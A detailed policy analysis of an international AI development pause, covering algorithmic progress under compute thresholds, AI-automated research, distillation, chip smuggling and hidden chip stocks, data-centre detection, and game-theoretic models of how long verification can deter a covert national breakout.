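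Barnett concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his study covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and work inside closed companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments, which is hard to explain if experiments need little compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that other ideas look unpromising at small scale but work at large scale, so a researcher with sixteen chips might discover an idea as important as the Transformer without realising its value.

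The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett expects that if this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, far above the limits Scher and colleagues propose. People with less compute would presumably learn to use it more carefully, so the trend may overstate how much they need.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used company data to study whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. It largely can in their basic model, but it hardly can in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, where progress needs both. They did not have enough data to choose between the two models. On the evidence so far, a strict limit on compute would probably slow the search for better methods, especially methods whose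 benefits show only at large scale, but would not end it.

### AI systems that do the research

The answer matters more now that AI systems do some of the research. According to Anthropic figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. The company also reported that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

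The effect on the speed of research is harder to judge. In a survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the figure at about four times, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a less subjective measure, which is how often contributors to OpenAI's Codex project complete very demanding pieces of code. They did so on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

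AI research could in principle speed itself up without more staff or chips, because better models do better research, which produces better models. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made research at least 15% more productive. Even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, research productivity has risen by only about 9% per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to grow, so the loop may become self-sustaining soon.

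A pause on training would break the loop by preventing the stronger models it needs. Existing models would still help researchers write code and plan experiments, because pauses usually allow inference. If chip production continued, companies could run more copies each year, but those copies would compete with experiments for chips. Phil Trammell writes in another Epoch AI report that even millions of automated researchers might have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

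Preventing research effort from growing during a pause could greatly slow the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, even without a legal ban on any research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, which suggests that doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. Suppose a pause holds annual effort, counting people, experiments and AI assistants, at its present level. By a rough calculation, total research would then reach about 6.5 times its starting amount after five years and 12 times after ten, and the compute needed would fall by the same factors. If efficiency instead kept growing threefold a year, the compute needed would fall 243-fold over five years and 59,000-fold over ten. Chan and colleagues cite higher estimates of the return to research, up to 1.9, where 1 means that doubling the research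 doubles efficiency. At 1.9, the reductions with constant effort would be about 35-fold and 110-fold.

### What a small project gains without inventing anything

A small project can improve by reading what others publish. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that most Chinese laboratories release both their source code and their weights. Epoch AI found that, in early 2026, the best models with public weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Other developers can reproduce even a closed result once they know it is possible. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) recounts that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

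Theft is quicker. A project that steals methods can skip the research but still has to train a model. If it steals the weights, which are the product of training, it can skip that too and needs only enough chips to run the model and perhaps refine it. Ho cites estimates that a single post-training technique often improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A compute threshold that counted only the refinement would miss most of the compute used to make the model.

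A project can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. The gain depends on what the project wants. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, and a version with 32 billion weights scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 72% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34%. For a broad range of abilities, *Keeping up with the GPTs* guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold, but probably less than tenfold. Companies can limit distillation by keeping their best models private, but it would remain possible during a pause that leaves existing systems in public use.

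None of these methods lets a project surpass the model it copies. Normally, the leaders gain another three months of progress while a copier completes a three-month training run. During a pause, the leading models stop improving, so a copier that is four months behind could catch up fairly early in a long pause. After that, it could advance only through its own discoveries or those that others accidentally reveal.

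### Openness and secrecy

Governments could try to keep new methods secret during a pause, but outsiders would then find it harder to check whether companies were keeping to the rules or whether their systems were safe. One of the authors of Plan A has put numbers on this trade-off for three possible policies:

| Policy | New methods that leak | Value of weights that leaks | Total progress a covert project could use | Safety information the public gets |
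|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

Under full transparency, companies publish their training code and algorithms but guard the weights and some of the data. Under filtered transparency, auditors and researchers work in isolation for long periods and pass on only the safety information that the parties have agreed to release. Under strict secrecy, they pass on almost nothing. (The original table labels the figures for methods as the share defended, but its totals are correct only if they are the share that leaks.)

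These figures are one author's judgements, except those for methods, which come from the team's supplement on transparency. The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. If methods accounted for three quarters, a covert project could use about 53% of progress under full transparency and 11% under strict secrecy. If many new methods help only at large scale, a small project would benefit less from them than the table implies.

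Plan A favors openness despite the leaks. Openness would let outside experts examine the systems, and Plan A predicts that companies will invest less in new methods if competitors can copy them at once. It also aims for the agreement itself to slow algorithmic progress, so that there is less to leak. One critic of the plan would instead restrict publication, arguing that AI progress has depended on researchers sharing their ideas and that the restriction would slow the whole field. The governments in the deal would still have the methods, however, and either could use them in a covert project.

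### What the rates mean over time

Small differences in the annual rate become enormous over a long pause. The table shows how many times less compute the same capability would need:

| Progress per year | After six months | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2× less | 7.6× less | 58× less |
| 3-fold | 1.7× less | 243× less | 59,000× less |
| 10-fold | 3.2× less | 100,000× less | 10 billion× less |

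The lowest rate is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the middle one is the traditional estimate, and the highest is Ho's best guess for recent years. The last figure in the table would mean that a single H100 could train a model like DeepSeek-R1 in less than a second, so it is not a realistic forecast. The possible improvements would almost certainly run out before then, though nobody knows when.

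Over six months, even the highest rate of algorithmic progress would weaken a threshold of 10^24 FLOP only slightly. The largest legal training run at the end of the pause would be worth about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by today's methods, still less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. After five years of threefold annual progress, the largest legal run would be worth about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the 10^25 to 10^26 that Barnett's comparison implies for the frontier models of 2025. To keep capability where it was, officials would have to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

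They would also have to choose how fast to lower the threshold, probably without a reliable measurement of algorithmic progress. If they assumed 1.5-fold progress a year and the true rate was tenfold, the threshold would be about 2.6 times too high after six months and 13,000 times too high after five years.

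## Hidden chips: how many there are, how long they last and whether they can be found

Lowering a threshold helps only where inspectors can apply it. Chips they don't know about or can't find are beyond any limit from the first day of a pause and keep working until they break. Some of these hidden chips belong to companies that never published what they bought, and smugglers have moved some past export controls. A government could also keep chips back for a covert project to continue banned AI development.

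### How many chips are unaccounted for

Researchers can trace most chips from seller to buyer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. (These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since they match Epoch AI's count in that unit for the end of 2025.) Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify most of these and leave perhaps a million chips, about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

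The figure of one million is a guess about how well the further work would go. It is also out of date, because at recent growth rates the world's stock is now probably closer to 50 million chips, and the unexplained remainder has probably grown too. Inspectors could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres hold only 15% of the chips, although Epoch AI did not set out to include smaller sites.

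Smuggling into China provides rare evidence of how many chips can escape official records when people have a strong reason to move them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

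Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from exports, using a list of alleged smuggling cases from indictments and press investigations. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up nine-tenths of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, journalists could not account for tens of thousands of chips that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

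The second estimate was based on sellers in China, where reselling these chips is legal and sellers advertise. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by annual sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. It did a similar calculation for 2025, then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI then drew thousands of random values from both estimates and averaged them, giving more weight to the estimate based on exports.

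The two results are close, but both ranges are very wide. Epoch AI estimates that anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling comes to light, and the data don't show where in that range the true share lies. Two outside estimates are not fully independent of each other or of Epoch AI's work. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to reach a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also based its model of Chinese sellers on the think tank's work.

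Evidence from late 2026 suggests a higher number. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, at about one kilowatt each. The total comes from a commercial database that outsiders cannot check, but trade records offer some support. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. For 2026, Nanos and colleagues put suspicious shipments in public statistics at $11 billion or more. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to Epoch AI's median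 gives 1.3 million, not far from the database's figure.

Gaps between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records are weak evidence of smuggling on their own. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them, so accurate records can disagree, and the category includes ordinary servers. But few people now dispute that smuggling is happening on a large scale. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

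The Chinese government may know about chips that were hidden from American customs officers, and if China joined a pause, it could declare them along with the rest. It could also declare the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which sit in commercial data centres that inspectors could visit. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, includes these rented chips when estimating that smuggled and remotely used chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. The smuggling figures therefore show how incomplete the records are, but are only indirect evidence of how many chips a covert project might have.

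For Plan A, the AI Futures Project estimated how much of the world's AI compute China could keep without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. It assumed that China would start setting chips aside a year before a deal, and that both this effort and American efforts to prevent it would be competent. The median estimate is about 0.5%, with an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%. This is the team's judgement, and its members disagreed about it. It makes sense that this figure is lower than the one for smuggling, because smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, often in orders of a few hundred, and a covert project would have to gather them without anyone revealing it.

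Applied to the stock at the end of 2025, the estimates compare as follows:

| What the estimate covers | Share of world AI compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with no known owner after further tracing | about 5% | about 1 million |
| Chips smuggled to China | 3% (1.4% to 8%) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Chips that a Plan A inventory would miss | 1.5% | 300,000 |
| Chips available to a competent covert project | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.4%) | 100,000 (20,000 to 280,000) |

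The rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. Epoch AI's figure of 1.12 million chips in China roughly matches the number China bought legally or made itself, which suggests that most of the smuggled chips are among the 3.36 million with other or unknown owners.

### How a hidden stock ages

The owner of a hidden stock can't easily replace chips that fail, so the stock shrinks. The rate is very uncertain. It depends on how long chips last, which Epoch AI puts at three to six years for a typical data-centre chip, and on whether they fail at random or wear out at about the same age.

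If failures are random and the average working life is *L* years, the share still working after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*L*). If chips wear out instead, the result depends on how old they were at the start. In a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, the average chip is only about a year old. These assumptions give the following survival rates:

| | After six months | After five years | After ten years |
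|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures, average life three years | 85% | 19% | 4% |
| Random failures, average life six years | 92% | 43% | 19% |
| Chips wear out at three years | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Chips wear out at six years | nearly 100% | 60% | 0% |

Chip ageing hardly matters in a six-month pause. After five years, 0 to 60% of a hidden stock might still work, and after ten years, 0 to about 20%. If chips fail at random and last four and a half years on average, the middle of Epoch AI's range, a third would still work after five years and a tenth after ten.

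Even this range may understate how long old chips can last, because commercial owners often have reason to retire hardware that still works. IFP, an American think tank, finds that developers have kept using each generation of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years, but this measures how long chips stay competitive rather than how long they last. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Someone who couldn't buy new chips would have no reason to throw away old ones. If careful use stretched the average life to ten years, 61% of chips would survive five years and 37% would survive ten.

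Cables, fans and power supplies are ordinary goods, but a failed AI chip or its memory is much harder to replace outside official channels. An owner could therefore hold some chips in reserve. If an owner had 100,000 chips with an average of six years' use in each and ran only half of them, about 8,300 would fail each year, and the other half could replace them for six years. The reserve would not add to the total amount of computing, but it would keep the cluster at a steady size, which helps with a training run that needs many chips at once.

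A hidden stock also becomes more expensive to run than new hardware, and after five years it might need five times as much electricity for the same work. If factories keep producing, the old chips become a tiny share of the world's total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 would contain two million chips if past growth continued, twenty times as many as the typical covert project in the table above. Inspectors would benefit little from either effect if a pause stopped chip production.

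Better methods can make up for broken chips. If chips fail at random and last three years on average, a stock loses about 28% of its chips a year, and methods that become 1.4 times as efficient each year cancel the loss. Even the lowest estimates of recent algorithmic progress are slightly faster than that. If the pause held research effort constant, so that methods became only 6.5 times as efficient over five years and 12 times over ten, the surviving chips could do 1.2 times as much work after five years as the full stock did at the start, but less than half as much after ten. If the chips lasted six years on average, they could do 2.8 times as much after five years and 2.3 times as much after ten. Chip failures could therefore end a covert project over a decade if research was slow and the chips were short-lived, but it would be unwise to count on this.

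### What inspectors can find from outside

The main signs of a data centre are its electricity use and its cooling equipment. An H100 and its share of the rest of the server draw about one kilowatt, so a cluster of 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors can find most sites of this size if nobody is trying to hide them, but are much less likely to find smaller ones.

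Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. A 10-megawatt data centre with 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. At one megawatt, operators normally use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, the cluster fits into a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings.

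The table shows how long clusters of these sizes would need for each of two training runs, assuming that their chips work at half their rated speed. The smaller run equals the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and the larger is around the top of the range for frontier models in 2025.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
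| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 7.6 months | 63 years |

Whether inspectors can find a hidden cluster before it completes a forbidden run therefore depends on both the compute limit and the length of the pause. If the concern is a run of 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips would not finish within six months, and one of 1,000 would not finish within five years. A ten-year pause would give the 1,000-chip cluster enough time, if enough of its chips lasted. If the concern is a run of 10^24 FLOP, satellites would help little even in a short pause, because a cluster a tenth of the size satellites can reliably detect would finish in about three weeks.

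The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed every site below. But only four sites were below 10 megawatts, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would miss all four about one time in sixteen. No tested site was between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test also doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

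Electricity records have a similar limit. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is few enough to visit. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about that much power. Steady use around the clock is a clue that a site is a data centre, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. The American energy statistics agency has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. Inspectors could see the records only if electricity companies cooperated.

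Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions can help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground site. They have to be close to the site, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

Deliberate hiding weakens all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The two think the upper end would be difficult to hide, and they describe the range as very uncertain. The range matters for a pause because the Plan A team's median covert project would have about 100,000 H100-equivalents if it began with chip counts from the end of 2025.

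The detection limit for satellite searches is measured in megawatts, so a site below it can do more computing as chips become more efficient. If a covert project could obtain new chips, a 10-megawatt site might hold the equivalent of 15,000 to 54,000 H100s after five years and 22,000 to 290,000 after ten, depending on which measured trend in power efficiency continued. A site with only old chips would not gain this capacity, so tracking new chips from the factory also helps keep satellite searches useful.

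A longer pause also gives inspectors more time to find a secret site, whose staff may talk, move abroad or fall out with their employer. Nobody has measured the chance of discovery, but if it were 10% a year, for example, inspectors would have a 41% chance of finding the site within five years and a 65% chance within ten. At 30% a year, the figures would be 83% and 97%. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments. Some members of the Plan A team expect better tools, including lie detectors, to make them very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but reliable versions of that technology do not yet exist.

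### Training across many small sites

The search for large data centres rests on the assumption that a large training run needs one. During training, chips must repeatedly share their adjustments to the model's weights, which is much faster inside one building than across a country, so developers have built ever larger sites. If researchers find ways to train with less communication between chips, distance will matter less and a large run will be less likely to need a large building.

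This could make detection much harder. A hundred sites with 100 H100-equivalents each would together have the same rated speed as one site with 10,000, but each site would look like an ordinary small business from the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten list low-bandwidth training, which needs only slow connections, among the developments that would make a compute threshold harder to maintain. Other verification specialists prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings for the same reason.

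Splitting a project across several sites would lengthen the times in the table above, because slower connections leave chips idle some of the time or force developers to use less efficient methods. More sites also mean more staff, deliveries and opportunities for mistakes. If each of 100 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery in a given year, inspectors would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. Whether that led them to the others would depend on how well the project kept its parts separate.

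A covert project could run small, separate experiments at different sites with hardly any communication between them. Many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a handful of chips. Even if a very large training run across many buildings remained impractical, scattered chips could still help researchers find better methods and prepare for a later run.

Planners of a six-month pause can probably assume that training methods will stay much as they are today, and a large hidden effort would need to have its equipment in place at the start. Over five or ten years, training methods may improve, and so may communication between chips, which could let developers spread training across smaller buildings. An inspection system based only on building size is therefore a poor choice for a long pause, even if it works well at first.

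### Why the opening inventory is worth more in a long pause

A full inventory would record every AI chip, its owner and its location when the pause begins. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments then track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for unknown chips only once. But tracking new chips won't reveal one that the inventory missed, so it will stay missing unless somebody finds it by chance.

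A hidden chip can do more computing in a longer pause. With an average life of three to six years, it would provide a little under half a year of computing during a six-month pause, 2.4 to 3.4 years during a five-year pause, and 2.9 to 4.9 years during a ten-year pause. So finding it on the first day prevents five to seven times as much secret computing in a five-year pause as in a six-month one. Extending the pause from five years to ten adds much less, because many of the chips would have failed by then, but better methods would make the computing done in the later years more valuable.

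By the same arithmetic, about 13,500 hidden H100s working together could complete a 10^26 FLOP run within six months. Over five years, 1,900 to 2,600 would be enough, and over ten years, 1,300 to 2,200. The first number is about 0.07% of the stock at the end of 2025, and the others are about 0.01%. An inventory would therefore have to be several times more accurate for a pause of five or ten years than for one of six months, before allowing for any improvement in methods.

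Existing estimates fall well short of that. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team thinks governments could find 98.5% of existing chips by inspecting the giant data centres and tracing the rest through the sales records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Even if governments found 99% of the 2025 stock, 200,000 H100-equivalents would be missing. An inventory therefore can't by itself rule out a forbidden training run, though it can limit the likely size of a covert project. It also matters whether the missing chips belong to one determined government or to hundreds of small firms with poor records.

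Combining sales records with physical searches would improve the count. If sales records missed 5% of chips and a search found four-fifths of those, only 1% would remain uncounted. This assumes the two methods miss chips for different reasons. Deliberately hidden chips are likely to be missed by both, so the last few percent are the hardest to find and probably the most dangerous.

The inventory also has to include the millions of chips that buyers have not yet installed. A satellite search for working data centres would miss them, but inspectors who asked soon enough would find them through delivery records. Companies close, equipment changes hands and employees forget, so a gap in the records that an accountant could explain within weeks may be impossible to resolve five years later.

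For a six-month pause, governments may reasonably settle for declarations from the largest chip owners, since a full count could take longer than the pause. If they think they might extend the pause, they have a reason to start the full count anyway. Waiting also makes the count harder, because even a good inventory might miss 1% of chips, and that 1% amounts to more chips as the stock grows.

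## How much time a country has to answer a secret advance

No inventory can rule out a covert project, so a country that stops its own AI development needs enough time to discover one and react. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan tries to calculate this time. The paper describes a leader and a follower six months behind, using one group's estimates for the United States and China. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The response window is how long the leader has to detect and answer a secret advance before losing its lead. In the main example, the leader can restart at once, so the window equals the catch-up time.

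### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure the gap between a leader and a follower. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. People usually quote the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one is a forecast.

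Gan expects the forward-looking gap to be longer if the leader halts, because the follower will have less and less to copy. Suppose that the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability, *a*, each month, and that copying closes a fixed share, *d*, of the remaining gap, *G*. The follower's speed is then *a* + *dG*. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that speed, and its size after *t* months is

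*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) *e*^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

where *G*₀ is the gap at the moment of the halt. Setting *G*(*t*) to zero gives the catch-up time:

*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*, where *u* = *dG*₀/*a*

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's copying to its own research at the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, its original lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀), and the catch-up time is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times as long. The two are equal if there is no copying, and the catch-up time grows relative to the original lag as the follower depends more on copying.

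For example, a follower that is six months behind and owes 80% of its progress to copying has a *u* of 4 and a *d* of about 13% a month. In the first six months after the halt, it closes about two thirds of the gap. By then it is moving at less than half its original speed, so the remaining third takes another six months.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the American lead is four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan calculates from these estimates that copying supplies 94% of China's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. A fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, gives 81%.

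The 81% is derived from the one-year estimate, so it can't be used as evidence for that estimate. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains each time they distil a new generation of American models. This supports the idea that copying matters, but not any particular percentage. The essay *America First* proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models, and admits that current views are mostly speculation. If copying contributed nothing, the catch-up time would be six months, the same as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 for a pause by the United States alone.

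### How long one country can pause alone

With these numbers, the leader can halt for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for therefore equals or exceeds the most the United States could gain by stopping alone. In the example above, even a six-month halt would cut the leader's lead from six months to about two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

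A leader that slows down can stay ahead for longer. When the follower has nearly caught up, it has almost nothing left to copy, so it can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's progress. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed at the same capability. The leader could stay just ahead by spending about 0.9% of its compute on capability research, instead of the normal 50%. But so small a lead would leave no time to respond to a surprise.

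Better security would add a few months. If the leader halved the rate of copying, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would raise it to 13.5 months. Both times are far too short for one country to pause alone for five years.

The benefit of a solo pause is less clear. In Gan's simulations, a one-year halt with continued safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% if all danger ends when one country reaches AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Perhaps that country could then protect everyone from the other's AI. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the chance falls only from 99% to 94%. The same assumption matters if both countries pause for two years, when the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends with the first country to reach that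 level and 79% if it lasts until both do.

### Why the window shrinks while both sides comply

If both countries pause, neither falls behind by waiting. Gan's agreement also forbids the follower from adopting the leader's methods, so the capability gap stays the same as long as both comply. The remaining danger is that one country secretly continues development.

The end date of a pause limits this danger. The leader will restart when it discovers a breach or when the pause expires, whichever comes first, and it keeps its lead if it restarts before the follower catches up. If catching up takes 12 months, a six-month pause, or any pause up to about a year, ends before a breakout could succeed, even if inspectors never find anything. During a five-year pause, the end date would protect the leader only in the last month or so.

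The longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower that starts cheating could catch up, because its stock of chips keeps growing. As in Gan's model of a single company, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that started cheating after a year would do its own research twice as fast as one that cheated on the first day, and it would have the same gap to close. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. It falls by less than half each year because extra chips don't speed up copying in this model.

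Inspectors who compared the two countries' best models would see no change during this time. A rule that they must detect any breach within a year would be strict enough at the start of the pause. But if they took ten months to detect a breach that began a year into the pause, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

Gan's main example covers a three-year pause. Extending the same equation gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months after a three-year pause and one month after a five-year pause. After a ten-year pause it would be about a day, but that would require a million-fold increase in compute, which nobody could pay for.

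### Inspection that deters cheating and is worth its price

Whether rivals would accept such an agreement depends on what they gain from it. Gan scores each outcome for a country: 2.5 if both countries pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other never answers, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. The scores combine these values with a penalty for developing or waiting and a chance of catastrophe that depends on how many countries are advancing. If both pause, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, each country expects half the control, and the penalty for waiting is 0.2, so the score is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

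Without inspection, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer a pause.

Inspection changes this if it makes cheating score lower on average than complying, which scores 2.5. A country that cheats scores 3.2 if the other country doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other country does find out and restarts. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery within the response window reaches 32%. If inspectors would discover a breach at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they do so within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). To deter cheating, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more inspection.

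Inspection also must not take more from either country than it gains by pausing. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, and Gan assumes that inspection reduces this gain by 27 × *m*. Neither country will therefore accept *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056, which corresponds to an average of 18 months to discover a breach. The two conditions meet when the window is 6.89 months long, which Gan calls the critical window.

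| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Average time to discovery needed to deter | Score after paying for inspection | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but this would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country. Even before then, Gan proves only that cooperation is possible, because both countries will still race if each expects the other to.

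This is also a weak form of deterrence. Inspectors would fail to find 68% of breakouts in time, and the agreement would hold only because a breakout was no longer worth the risk. A government that wanted a 90% chance of finding a breakout in time would need six times as much inspection, and neither country would buy that much at Gan's price, even on the first day.

### What moves the end date

The figure of month 18.9 comes from one set of inputs, and changing just one of them can make the agreement last more than a year longer or prevent it from starting.

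| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| A secret advance by the leader also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
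| The leader would gain 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Copying supplies 41% of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| The follower matches the leader's compute and copies nothing | Never starts |

Halving the cost of inspection lets a three-year pause last its full term. By month 31.8, only about four months remain, which is less time than a rival would need to catch up with the leader.

Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan's simulations suggest it would cut the remaining risk during a three-year pause by about a third. That would raise the score for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6, so both countries would pay for more inspection and have less reason to cheat. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research raises the cost of inspection by less than 27%.

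Each month a country needs to restart AI development leaves one month less to detect a secret advance. Engineers would have to bring idle training clusters back into use, and leaders would have to agree that the evidence justified restarting. Preparing for both before the pause starts would be an easy way to extend the agreement.

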